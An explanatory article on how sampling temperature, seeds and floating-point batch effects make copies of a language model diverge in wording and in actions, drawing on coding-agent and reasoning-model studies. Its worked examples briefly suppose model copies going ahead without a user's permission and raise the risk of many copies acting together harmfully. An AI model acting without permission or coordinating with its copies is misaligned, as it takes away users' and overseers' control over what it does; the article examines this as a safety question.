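# Sampling temperature and random seeds: how they make copies of one AI model diverge, and whether randomizing copies makes them safer

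## How chance enters a language model's output

When a large language model writes text, sampling temperature controls how much chance affects the output, and the random seed determines which random numbers the computer uses. Both settings matter most when many copies of one model run at once.

A developer trains a model once, producing a single set of weights, the numbers that turn a stretch of text into predictions about what comes next. The developer then runs those same weights for every customer. Each running session is an *instance*, or copy. One instance may be drafting a letter while another repairs a program. They differ in their *context*, which is all the text an instance has available when it produces the next bit of output, including its instructions, the conversation so far, the results of any tools it has used and everything it has already written.

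Two instances with the same weights and the same context usually write different things, because the software that picks each word normally picks at random. If a model is inclined to do something harmful in a certain situation, and ten thousand copies meet that situation, it matters a lot for safety whether all of them do it or only a handful. Random word choice might make the copies act differently, or it might only vary their phrasing.

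### One token at a time

Language models produce text in *tokens*, units that may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from one run to the next, describes the process as a loop. The network takes in the whole context and produces a raw score, called a *logit*, for every token in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Separate software, called the decoder, then picks one token and appends it to the context, and the loop repeats.

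Chance enters at the decoder, which chooses each token using the probabilities the network computes. The network's own computation has no random step, so the same context normally produces the same probabilities. Tiny rounding differences, which depend on how a server groups its requests, can still change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher. The decoder can also avoid chance by always taking the top-scoring token, a method called greedy decoding. More often it samples, drawing one token at random according to the computed probabilities.

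Because every token joins the context, one different draw changes the odds for everything after it. Hydari and Iqbal count about 10^94 possible twenty-token continuations with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Models that reason in writing before they answer produce that reasoning by the same loop, so an instance may have made thousands of random draws before it reaches the token that determines what it will do.

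### What temperature does

Temperature, written *T*, is the number by which the decoder divides all the logits before it turns them into probabilities. If *z_i* is the logit of token *i*, the probability of that token is

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

or, more briefly, *p_i* is proportional to exp(*z_i*/*T*). A high temperature shrinks the differences between logits and flattens the distribution. A low one stretches the differences, so that the top token takes nearly everything. The formula breaks down at *T* = 0, where it would divide by zero, and software treats that setting as an instruction to decode greedily. The name comes from physics, where heat spreads a system over more of its possible states. Peeperkorn and colleagues, in *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (2024), credit the parameter to a 1985 paper by Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski,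 and give its usual range as 0 to 2.

Suppose, for simplicity, that an instance has only two options, asking a user for permission or going ahead without it, and that the logit for asking is higher by 5. The probability of going ahead is then 1/(1 + exp(5/*T*)). The table shows this probability at three temperatures, along with the probabilities for a smaller and a larger logit gap.

| Logit gap | Less favoured option at T = 0.5 | at T = 1 | at T = 2 |
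|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.00005 | 0.0067 | 0.076 |
| 10 | 0.000000002 | 0.00005 | 0.0067 |

The probability depends only on the gap divided by the temperature, so a wider gap takes a proportionally higher temperature to produce the same probability. A gap of 10 at *T* = 2 gives the same 0.0067 as a gap of 5 at *T* = 1. If a thousand instances face the choice with a gap of 5, on average about seven go ahead without permission at *T* = 1 and about 76 at *T* = 2. With a gap of 10, the expected number is only 0.05 at *T* = 1, so in most groups of that size no instance goes ahead, and it rises to about seven at *T* = 2.

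Rare choices gain the most in proportion, though. Going from *T* = 1 to *T* = 2 multiplies the chance of the less favoured option by 1.4 when the gap is 1, by 11 when the gap is 5, and by nearly 150 when the gap is 10. The largest multipliers apply to acts the model almost never commits, so raising the temperature to make copies diverge also raises the number of copies that commit them. If the model instead favours the harmful option by a gap of 5, doubling the temperature to 2 still leaves about 92 copies in a hundred choosing it.

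The table omits a step found in many real systems, which discard the least likely tokens before sampling. Top-p sampling, a common method, keeps only the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to some threshold. A modest change in temperature can therefore determine whether an option can be chosen at all. With a threshold of 0.95 and a gap of 5, the less favoured option is discarded at *T* = 1, because the favourite already covers 99.3%. At *T* = 2 the favourite covers only 92.4%, so the other option stays in, with a 7.6% chance of being chosen.

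The other complication is that a decision seldom depends on one token with a fixed gap. If an instance first reasons for several hundred tokens, the tokens sampled along the way shape the context for the decision, so two copies can reach it with quite different gaps. The table covers only the last step, and only experiments can show how much divergence the earlier steps add.

Raising the temperature makes a model's answers more varied, but not necessarily better. The University of New Mexico's teaching guide *The temperature parameter* (2026) shows one model's suggestions for an unconventional cat name. At a temperature of 0.2, all three answers were versions of "Sir Whiskerflame", while at 1.4 they included "SpaghettiOs" and "Zorblax". The guide also reports that Peeperkorn and colleagues found temperature only weakly correlated with novelty and moderately correlated with incoherence.

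Some models do not let users change the temperature. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 return an error when a request sets the temperature to anything but its default. Customers who want more or less variation among copies of these models have to find another way to get it.

### Seeds, and one draw worked through

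For sampling, computers usually use a pseudo-random number generator rather than physical randomness. This is an algorithm that turns a starting number, the *seed*, into a long list of numbers that look random for practical purposes. The same seed always gives the same list. *How Claude’s text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) compares this to a game of Monopoly in which the players read their moves off the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The game feels as random as any other, but anyone who starts at the same place in pi gets the same moves.

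The sampler picks a token by checking where a random number falls among the tokens' probabilities. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives an example in which the context is "The dog chased" and the vocabulary has only three tokens, with logits of 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car". At *T* = 1, the probabilities are 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099. When these are placed end to end on a line from 0 to 1, "cat" takes the stretch from 0 to 0.659, "ball" runs from there to 0.901, and "car" has the rest. If the random number generator produces 0.85, the number falls in the stretch for "ball", so the text continues "The dog chased ball".

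The same random number can pick a different token at another temperature. At *T* = 0.5, the stretch for "cat" reaches to 0.864, so 0.85 picks "cat". At *T* = 2, "cat" and "ball" together reach only to 0.806, so 0.85 picks "car". The token depends on both the random number and the distribution, and two instances write the same token when each one's number falls in the stretch for that token under its own distribution. This leaves four cases to consider.

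| | Same seed | Different seeds |
|---|---|---|
| **Same context** | Identical text, token for token | Same odds at first, separate draws; the texts part at the first draw that picks a different token |
| **Different contexts** | Same random numbers applied to different odds; tokens tend to match where the odds are close | Separate draws from different odds; any agreement comes from the weights and from what the contexts have in common |

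The top left case follows by simple induction, as Hydari and Iqbal explain. Equal contexts give equal probabilities, and equal seeds give equal random numbers. So both copies pick the same token, their contexts stay equal, and the argument repeats at the next step. Their demonstration script loads the small model GPT-2 twice on an ordinary processor and gives both copies the same prompt and seed. Sampling stays on, at a temperature of 0.8, but the two copies should still produce identical text. The result depends on the arithmetic being exactly repeatable. Some commercial providers let users set a seed but may promise only their best effort at repeating a result, since the underlying system can change. Copies with the same seed can also diverge if one looks up a web page that has changed since the other looked, because their contexts differ from then on.

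Copies that start from the same context with different seeds soon move from the top right case to the bottom right, because once they draw different tokens, their contexts differ too. Most deployed copies start in the bottom right, since they have different users and tasks. Copies in this case can still agree almost all the time. If the weights give the same option a probability of 0.999 in both contexts, two copies agree 99.8% of the time, even though they share no random numbers.

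The bottom left case is unusual because two copies that read slightly different prompts but use the same seed will often pick the same token. They draw the same random number, so their choices differ only when the token probabilities have shifted enough to move a boundary between tokens past that number. How often this happens can be calculated exactly. In ordinary text, the match is easily lost. If one copy's sentence runs a word longer, the thirtieth random number no longer applies to the same point in both texts.

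### Private and shared randomness

Randomness is *private* when each instance makes its own draws, and *shared* when several instances use the same draws or can all see them. When people say that copies of a model vary, they usually have private randomness in mind, and some techniques depend on it. Self-consistency, for example, takes several answers from one model and chooses the majority answer. *SOLO* (2026), a paper on watermarks, notes that such methods assume independent responses.

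A form of shared randomness is already widely used in text watermarking. A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets the holder of a secret key estimate whether a model wrote a passage. When the model has several good candidates for the next word, Anthropic's version uses the key and the preceding few words in place of an ordinary random number generator. Anthropic's list of watermarked models runs from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Mythos 5.2. If two instances use the same key and have just written the same few words, they draw on the same source of randomness, even when they serve different people on different machines.

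How closely the watermark ties copies together depends on its design. The strictest kind leaves no randomness that is separate for each copy, and *GumbelSoft* (2024), which proposed a looser variant, reports that such a scheme gives identical responses to identical queries. Claude's watermark is probably less strict. Sebastian Raschka interprets the published material to mean that the key and the recent tokens produce a score for each candidate token, and the decoder then samples with a bias towards high-scoring candidates. That would leave some of the choice to each copy's own random draws. The watermark works on low-stakes choices, such as "overcast" or "grey" for the weather, and Anthropic says it has no effect where only one word is right. It gives copies a shared source of chance in their wording, but there is no obvious reason to expect it to make their decisions agree.

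### Different words, same act

Two copies of a model can word every sentence differently and still do the same thing. Suppose two copies of a customer-service agent, a model that can call tools as well as write, receive the same complaint about a refund. One writes "Let me look into that order" and calls the order-lookup tool. The other writes "I'm sorry about the trouble, I'll check your purchase first" and calls the same tool for the same order. Their tokens differ, which is *divergence in text*. If the second copy had passed the case to a human instead, that would be *divergence in conduct*, a difference in what the copies decide or do.

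How much two outputs differ in wording is a poor guide to how much they differ in meaning or effect. In Hydari and Iqbal's version of the refund case, looking up the order and escalating it are different actions, but the two short tool calls differ by only a few tokens. Long passages can vary a good deal in wording and still mean the same thing. In the University of New Mexico guide, a small open model, Qwen3 14B, explained the origin of the Japanese name Kannon at three temperatures. The phrasing changed each time, but the account of the name's passage from Sanskrit through Chinese into Japanese stayed correct even at 1.4, where the only visible error was a Sanskrit name in the wrong script. These few hand-picked samples illustrate the distinction but are far too few to measure anything.

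Temperature directly affects what an agent does when the random draw selects its next action. In Hydari and Iqbal's example, a refund agent has four possible next steps. The probability of looking up the order is 0.869 at *T* = 0.5, 0.637 at *T* = 1 and 0.453 at *T* = 2, while the probability of refusing the request outright rises from 0.001 to 0.019 to 0.079. Two copies that draw independently would take the same step about 76% of the time at *T* = 0.5, 47% at *T* = 1 and 32% at *T* = 2. The logits are invented for teaching, so these percentages don't describe an actual product, but the example shows that copies can act differently at ordinary temperatures when several actions are plausible.

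For agents, the natural thing to compare is the *trajectory*, which Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) define in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* as the full sequence of messages in a run, including the model's reasoning, its tool calls and the tools' responses. Two trajectories that diverge at an early word can still end in the same repair to a program, or they can end in different ones. Counting the differing tokens doesn't show which happened, so someone has to look at what the agents did.

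Sampling more or less guarantees that copies of a model will write different things. It is harder to determine how far their actions diverge from the same starting point, whether using the same seed would make them act alike again, and whether deliberately randomizing them helps if the danger is that they act together.

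## A thousand identical requests at temperature zero

Copies of a model that start from the same context can write different text at a temperature of zero, even though the decoder makes no random draws and the copies should match whatever their seeds. Horace He and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab found this in September 2025 when they tested an ordinary serving setup.

For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model from Alibaba, and let each answer run to 1,000 tokens. The lab got 80 different completions, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

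All the completions matched for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At token 103, 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Two completions picked at random would agree at that point about 98% of the time, but they would match over the full 1,000 tokens less than 8% of the time, because no version appeared more than 78 times among the 1,000 completions.

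Queens is part of New York City, so both continuations are true, and the first split was only in wording. But decoding at temperature zero involves no random sampling, so something else made eight copies produce a different token from the rest.

### Addition that depends on order

Computers store most non-whole numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. The lab's post illustrates this with a format that has room for three digits. Adding 1,230 and 23.4 should give 1,253.4, but the format can only hold 1,250. When a computer adds a small number to a much larger one, it loses some or all of the small one, so the order of a sum can change its result. The post's extreme case uses 0.1 and 10^20, which programmers write as 1e20:

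$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0 \qquad\qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

On the left, the exact value of the first sum has 22 significant digits, but the usual format holds about 16, so rounding drops the 0.1 and subtracting 10^20 leaves zero. On the right, the two large numbers cancel first, leaving 0.1.

Milder versions of this happen all the time in a language model, since every logit comes out of long chains of sums. Models also usually run in BF16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant decimal digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. The next number after 1 that BF16 can represent is about 1.0078. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is just large enough for the total to round up to 1.0078. If it adds them to 1 one at a time, the total rounds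 back to 1 each time.

### Why the order changes

A server usually groups waiting requests into a batch and runs them through the model together. The software divides up the arithmetic to suit the size of the batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains how this changes the order of addition, using a sum of four numbers, *a* to *d*. If a request is alone on a chip with two processing units, the software splits the sum between them to keep both busy, and computes (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). If there are four requests, each unit has enough work without splitting sums, so it takes whole requests and adds the numbers in each from left to right, as ((*a* + *b*) + *c*) + *d*. The two orders give the same answer in ordinary algebra, but in floating point the last digits can differ.

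So the logits for one user's request depend slightly on how busy the server is. Other users' requests affect them only through the size of the batch, which can change the order in which numbers are added; the text of those requests doesn't matter. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found in its tests that some changes in batch size have no effect, because the software divides the work the same way for a range of sizes.

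Thinking Machines Lab rejects the usual earlier explanation, which blamed parallel processing. A graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most of these models, does thousands of calculations at once, and according to that explanation, it adds up the partial results in whatever order they finish. Some GPU programs do work that way, but the ones that compute a language model's output typically don't. When the lab ran the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the results matched to the last bit. A server that received exactly the same set of requests again would also return the same outputs, but its load varies unpredictably, so the outputs can differ. The lab expects the same problem on other kinds of processor. Its post quotes a version of the older explanation from Yuan and colleagues' paper, but their measurements don't depend on it, because they varied the batch size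 and the hardware directly.

### From a rounding error to a different answer

These errors usually don't change which token is chosen, because the top token's logit is well above the next one. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, measured the gap between the two highest logits at 2.6 million points in the output of three small models. The median gap was between 4 and 19, depending on the model, but at about 1% of the points the gap was below 0.1. If those two tokens were the only options, a gap of 0.1 would give them probabilities of roughly 52% and 48% at a temperature of 1. Greedy decoding always picks the token with the highest logit, so when the gap is this small, a tiny shift in the logits can change which token it picks. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, one run gave "know" a probability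 of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another run of the same prompt gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%.

After the first such swap, the contexts differ and the texts quickly diverge. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, sent 350 requests to the model Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, then sent them again to a busy server and compared 512 tokens of output from each pair. The two versions commonly matched for hundreds of tokens. After the first difference, most pairs that began to match again diverged again almost immediately.

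Longer outputs give more chances for a swap. If the chance is one in 1,000 at each token, a 100-token answer has about a 10% chance of diverging, a 1,000-token answer has about a 63% chance, and a 10,000-token answer is almost certain to diverge. This makes the outputs of reasoning models harder to reproduce, because these models may write many thousands of tokens before they answer.

### Number formats and hardware

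Yuan and colleagues measured how much this affects test scores. They ran four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with greedy decoding in 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. They repeated the runs in three number formats. The table gives their results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, on two sets of mathematics problems. Each figure is a standard deviation across the 12 configurations.

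| | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored bits for the significant digits | 7 | 10 | 23 |
| Accuracy on AIME'24, percentage points | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| Accuracy on MATH500, percentage points | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| Length of answers on AIME'24, tokens | 9,190 | 5,990 | 0 |

AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so one changed answer moves the score by more than three points, which makes the 9-point figure less dramatic than it looks. Even so, the reasoning models varied more than the others. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which doesn't reason at length before answering, had a standard deviation in accuracy of 1.7 points on the same problems in BF16.

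Computing with more digits makes rounding errors smaller, so fewer near-ties can go either way. On MATH500, over 90% of the reasoning model's answers diverged somewhere in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. But FP32 takes twice as much memory and time as BF16. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and computes in 32. It kept divergence below 3.4% and used 34% less memory than full FP32.

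Cooper and colleagues found that extra precision reduces the number of swaps in proportion to the size of the errors, but there is no threshold below which swaps stop. Across three generations of GPU, between 31% and 100% of problems in their BF16 runs got different text on at least two of the chips. On a single type of GPU, changing only the batch made as many as a quarter of the outputs differ. The standard prompt template for one of their models, Llama-3.2-3B, also inserts the current date, so runs on either side of midnight had different contexts. This alone could make more than a third of outputs differ, so they had to fix the date before measuring anything else.

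### How often the answer changes

Most of these measurements compare text, which is far less stable than the answers. On MATH500, more than 90% of the reasoning model's outputs diverged in BF16, but its accuracy varied by only about one percentage point. Accuracy can hide changed answers, since a configuration could lose one correct answer and gain another without changing its total. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) counts changes problem by problem. On 1,319 school mathematics questions, changing only the load on the server changed the answers to 33, or 2.5%.

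Mathematics problems have a right answer that can be reached in many ways, so these rates may not carry over to decisions about how to act. In Cooper and colleagues' BF16 runs, though, moving to another type of GPU typically changed the gap between the top two tokens by about 0.06, which is too small to reverse a 5-logit preference for asking permission or for going ahead without it. At temperature zero, copies that reach such a decision with the same strong preference will all act on it. They can still diverge if an earlier near-tie sends their reasoning in different directions, which is more likely for agents that work through many steps.

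### Making the copies identical

Thinking Machines Lab fixed this by making the computation *batch-invariant*, which means the software adds up the numbers for each request in the same order however many other requests are in the batch. The lab rewrote the three operations in the model that involve long sums. For matrix multiplication, it divided the work the same way for every batch size. For attention, the operation that draws on earlier parts of the text, ordinary software might divide a sum over 1,000 earlier tokens into four groups of 250 one time and a different number of groups the next. The lab's version always uses groups of 256 and puts any remainder in a smaller last group, so 1,000 tokens become three groups of 256 and one of 232.

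With these changes, all 1,000 completions of the Feynman prompt were identical, but the software ran more slowly. Matrix multiplication lost about 20% of its performance. In a test of the whole system, a single GPU running the smaller Qwen3-8B took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short texts with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds after the lab improved the attention step. The lab had not tried hard to optimize the batch-invariant software.

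Developers have their own reasons to accept this slowdown. In reinforcement learning, one program runs the model to produce answers, and another uses them to adjust the model's weights. If the two programs round differently, training can become unstable, and in one of the lab's runs the reward collapsed partway through. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving models, soon added batch-invariant modes. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) credits the lab's work as the basis for SGLang's version. The Chinese developer DeepSeek built batch-invariant computation into both training and serving for its V4 models, with "minimal performance overhead" according to its own report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

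Others have found the overhead substantial, and several groups tried to reduce it in 2026. Gond and colleagues let the server generate text in the fast, unreliable way, then recheck it in fixed-size chunks and redo whatever doesn't match. Zhao and colleagues process each prompt alone, then pad every batch to the same size with dummy entries so that the order of addition stays the same. Xin and colleagues keep most of the fast software and hold constant only the few settings that normally depend on the batch.

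| Measurement | Ordinary serving | Existing batch-invariant mode | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gond and colleagues: tokens per second for 11 requests, one of which needs exact output | 931 | 415 | 911 |
| Zhao and colleagues: milliseconds to add one token to each of 32 requests | 19.4 | 88.4 | 32.6 |
| Xin and colleagues: time per token, relative to ordinary serving | 1 | 1.67 to 10.3 | 1.04 to 1.17 |

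Each group measured its own method on different models and workloads, so the rows can't be used to rank the methods. They suggest, though, that the slowdown from exact repetition is shrinking. Xin and colleagues' low figures depend on tuning the settings for the expected traffic, and settings tuned for the wrong kind of traffic could make the server about four times slower.

A serving program's "deterministic" mode doesn't guarantee identical results, either. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested these modes in vLLM and SGLang by comparing logits bit for bit. With Llama-3.1-8B, vLLM's mode passed every test. With Gemma3-4B, both programs produced mismatches in every category, including when only the batch changed. A mismatch in the logits can change a token, but doesn't always. Qin and colleagues wrote their own serving program, proved mathematically that its outputs don't depend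 on the batch, and found no mismatches in 5,488 comparisons. Their program runs more slowly than vLLM and SGLang do in their ordinary modes.

Batch invariance also only makes copies match on the same kind of hardware. A company that runs copies on several types of GPU would need something like Cooper and colleagues' method, which fixes the order of addition in most of the model regardless of the chip. In all their tests, the output still differed between GPUs on only one problem, and even there the final answer was the same. Copies that sample with a shared seed need this engineering too.

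On ordinary servers, a temperature of zero doesn't make copies identical, and whoever runs the server decides whether making them identical is worth the drawbacks. Customers of hosted models usually don't get that choice. Anthropic warns in its documentation, as quoted in *GYROval* (2026), that results at temperature zero "will not be fully deterministic". Some services ignore the setting. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which reports on language models taking an economics exam, cites DeepSeek's documentation for a reasoning model that accepts a temperature from the user but doesn't use it. A customer who sets it to zero still gets ordinary sampling.

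## Sixty thousand runs of coding agents that started alike

A coding agent repeatedly writes some reasoning, runs a command and reads the output, so an early difference in wording has many chances to grow into a difference in what the agent does. Bjarnason and colleagues at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm measured how far such agents diverge when every run starts from an identical context.

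Their tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues that people reported in open-source software projects. For each issue, an agent writes a *patch*, a change to the project's code, and automated tests check whether the patch works. The team ran three models: Qwen3-32B from Alibaba; DeepSWE-preview, which is Qwen3-32B with further training for coding; and Devstral-2, a 123-billion-parameter coding model from the French company Mistral. Each model ran in two agent frameworks, the programs that carry out a model's commands and return the results. The team wrote one of them, a minimal framework called nano-agent. The other, R2E-Gym, has more features, and DeepSWE's developers had used it to train their model.

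Each combination ran ten times per task at its developers' recommended temperature and ten times at temperature zero. This produced 60,000 trajectories, averaging about 31 tool calls each.

### The first different token

At a temperature of 1.0, half of all pairs of DeepSWE runs had diverged by the fifth token. At a temperature of zero, where the differences start with rounding errors, the median point of divergence was token 56. The table gives these medians and those for Qwen3-32B, all from nano-agent, with some arithmetic on what they imply.

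| Model and temperature | Median position of the first different token | Implied chance of a match at each token | Implied chance of matching for 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE at 1.0 | 5 | 0.87 | 0.000001 |
| Qwen3-32B at 0.6 | 9 | 0.93 | 0.0005 |
| Qwen3-32B at 0 | 32 | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| DeepSWE at 0 | 56 | 0.99 | 0.29 |

If two copies match at each token with probability *a*, they match for *L* tokens in a row with probability *a^L*. The third column gives the value of *a* that makes *a^L* equal one half when *L* is the median. Even when *a* is 0.99, the chance of matching for 1,000 tokens is about 0.004%.

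So a temperature of zero delays the first difference, but the typical pair still diverged within the first 1% of the trajectory. It also didn't make success rates steadier. Their standard deviation across the ten runs was between 0.7 and 1.8 percentage points, and it was no lower at zero than at the recommended temperature in any of the six combinations of model and framework. DeepSWE also solved far fewer tasks at zero (20.4% in nano-agent, compared with 31.4% at 1.0), while Devstral-2's success rate hardly changed.

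### How a phrase became a failed patch

One task involves Django, a widely used framework for building websites. Django's Paginator class splits long lists into pages, and the task was to let programmers loop over those pages directly. Bjarnason and colleagues compare two runs of Qwen3-32B on this task, both in nano-agent at temperature zero.

The first 93 tokens of the two runs were identical. At token 94, one agent continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". At this point they differed only in phrasing. The first agent then assumed it knew which file to look in, and its first command searched only that file, while the second agent searched the whole directory. The first agent had the right file but inserted its new code in the wrong place, which broke the program's syntax, and the tests failed. The second agent looked at the code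 more carefully, found the right place and solved the task.

Small differences in the context can eventually lead an agent to run a different command. Until then, the copies have read the same things and differ only in what they have written. Once they run different commands, they get different results and so work from different information. Neither copy can notice this, since each sees only its own trajectory.

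The example doesn't prove that the choice between "search" and "check" decided the outcome. Both runs went through many more near-ties afterwards, and a second attempt that started from "Let me search" might have succeeded. To find out, someone would have to restart the agent many times from each wording and compare the success rates.

Other experiments also find that agents' runs tend to diverge early. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, gave four models 200 questions that require combining facts from several documents, and ran each question ten times at a temperature of 0.7. The agents had three tools, for searching for documents, reading them and submitting an answer. Ten runs of the same question produced an average of 2.3 different sequences of actions with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2 with Llama 3.1 70B. Llama's runs first diverged at the second step on half of the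 questions, compared with 4% to 6% of questions for Claude and GPT-5. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) reports a test of six models in which 60% of first divergences came within the first two tool calls. Consistency dropped most on tasks with ambiguous instructions, which had several reasonable ways to begin.

### Where the branching happens

The formula *a^L* treats every token alike, but tokens differ enormously in how likely two copies are to choose the same one. Researchers usually measure this with *entropy*, which is

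$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where *p_i* is the probability of token *i*. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token and 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, calculated the entropy at more than a million token positions in the reasoning of Qwen3-8B, a small model, as it worked on competition mathematics at a temperature of 1. Entropy was below 0.01 at about half of the positions and above 0.672 at only a fifth. If just two tokens were possible, an entropy of 0.01 would mean probabilities of about 99.87% and 0.13%, and two copies drawing separately would pick the same token 99.7% of the time. An entropy of 0.672 would mean probabilities of about 60% and 40%, and the copies would match 52% of the time. A single 60–40 split therefore lowers the chance of identical text about as much as 250 of the near-certain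 tokens combined.

The near-certain tokens are mostly word endings, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions. Words with high entropy include "wait", "however", "suppose" and "thus", which often begin a new step or change direction. Wang and colleagues call these *forking tokens* and tested their role by giving them a different temperature from the rest. Lowering the temperature for forking tokens reduced the model's mathematics scores much more than lowering it for the others. Raising it for forking tokens gave much better scores than raising it for the others, where a higher temperature could turn the output into nonsense. An ordinary temperature setting applies to both kinds of token, so some of the variety it adds comes from mistakes where only one token makes sense.

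A high-entropy token isn't necessarily a decision, though. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens had anything to do with planning a solution. Most only changed the phrasing or the details of a calculation. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a position where the model could write either "company" or "company's". The entropy is high, but the reasoning goes the same way with both. The Django example needs essentially the test that this paper proposes, which is to swap in the alternative token, let the model continue, and check whether anything important changes.

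The places that do matter can look trivial. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026), which picks out forks to explore several solutions to a problem, found that 83% of its forks on one set of competition problems came during a key step or right after one. The tokens were often just a variable, a digit or an equals sign.

Copies that take different actions can still reach the same answer. On 8% to 38% of Mehta's document questions, depending on the model, runs took at least four different sequences of actions and most still got the right answer. But answers were correct more often on questions that produced one or two sequences (82% to 87%) than on those that produced four or more (41% to 65%). Much of this gap comes from the difficulty of the questions, since hard questions lead to both more varied actions and more errors. Once Mehta controlled for difficulty, the link between varied actions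 and errors disappeared for Claude and weakened for the other three models.

### How far the task decides the outcome

The result of one attempt at a task helps predict the result of the next, so the early differences in text don't send agents off in random directions. DeepSWE in R2E-Gym, at its recommended temperature, succeeded in 34.4% of its attempts. In five attempts at each task, it solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once and 15.5% every time.

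If instead every attempt at every task had the same independent 34.4% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five attempts would be 1 − 0.656^5, or about 88%. The chance of five successes would be 0.344^5, or about 0.5%. The table compares these predictions with the actual results, and does the same for Devstral-2 in nano-agent, which succeeded in 63.5% of its attempts.

| Share of tasks, in five attempts | Never solved | Solved sometimes | Solved every time |
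|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, measured | 47.1% | 37.4% | 15.5% |
| DeepSWE, if the task made no difference | 12.1% | 87.4% | 0.5% |
| Devstral-2, measured | 23.8% | 27.1% | 49.1% |
| Devstral-2, if the task made no difference | 0.6% | 89.0% | 10.3% |

DeepSWE got the same result in all five attempts on 62.6% of the tasks, and Devstral-2 did so on 72.9%. If each model had the same chance of success on every task, those figures would be about 13% and 11%. Chance made a big difference on the remaining tasks, where each model succeeded in about half of its attempts.

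These numbers also limit the agreement rate, the probability that two copies with the same task both succeed or both fail. When five attempts split three to two, four of the ten possible pairs agree, and when they split four to one, six do. The agreement rate must therefore be between 78% and 85% for DeepSWE and between 84% and 89% for Devstral-2. If the task made no difference, it would be about 55% for both models.

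*WatchPoint* (2026), which tests agents on web development, provides a more direct measurement. It ran each of two models twice on the same tasks at temperature zero and compared the results from before the two experiments differed in any way. The outcome flipped between passing and failing on 113 of 980 tasks with M2.7 and 104 of 820 with GLM-5, so the runs agreed on 88.5% and 87.3% of tasks. Some of that agreement may come from tasks that were too hard for the model to pass in either run.

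Copies can reach the same outcome without influencing one another, because their shared weights and task can make that outcome very likely for every copy, even though each draws its own random numbers.

Five attempts can make an agent's results on a task look more consistent than they are. A task that an agent solves one time in ten has a 59% chance of appearing in the "never solved" column. Pass-or-fail results also miss differences between attempts, since two copies can fail with completely different patches or pass with different designs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores *outcome consistency*, which is whether an agent's attempts at a task all succeed or all fail, separately from *trajectory consistency*, which is how similar its actions are along the way.

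### The same test with frontier models

Bjarnason and colleagues tested only mid-sized open models, and only on coding. Several 2026 studies ran larger models repeatedly on the same tasks, which allows the same comparison. *Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) used 50 of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, with five attempts at each. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) had agents fill in auditors' worksheets from a company's records, with eight attempts at each of 45 tasks. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 507 customer-service and office tasks, such as changing a hotel booking, with 20 attempts at each.

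| Model | Study | Average success | Attempts per task | Every attempt succeeded | Predicted if the task made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mehta | 65% | 5 | 54% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Huang and colleagues | 69.2% | 8 | 44.4% | 5.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Huang and colleagues | 65.8% | 8 | 31.1% | 3.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Li and colleagues | 66.5% | 20 | 47.5% | 0.03% |
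| Kimi K3 | Li and colleagues | 57.4% | 20 | 17.6% | 0.001% |

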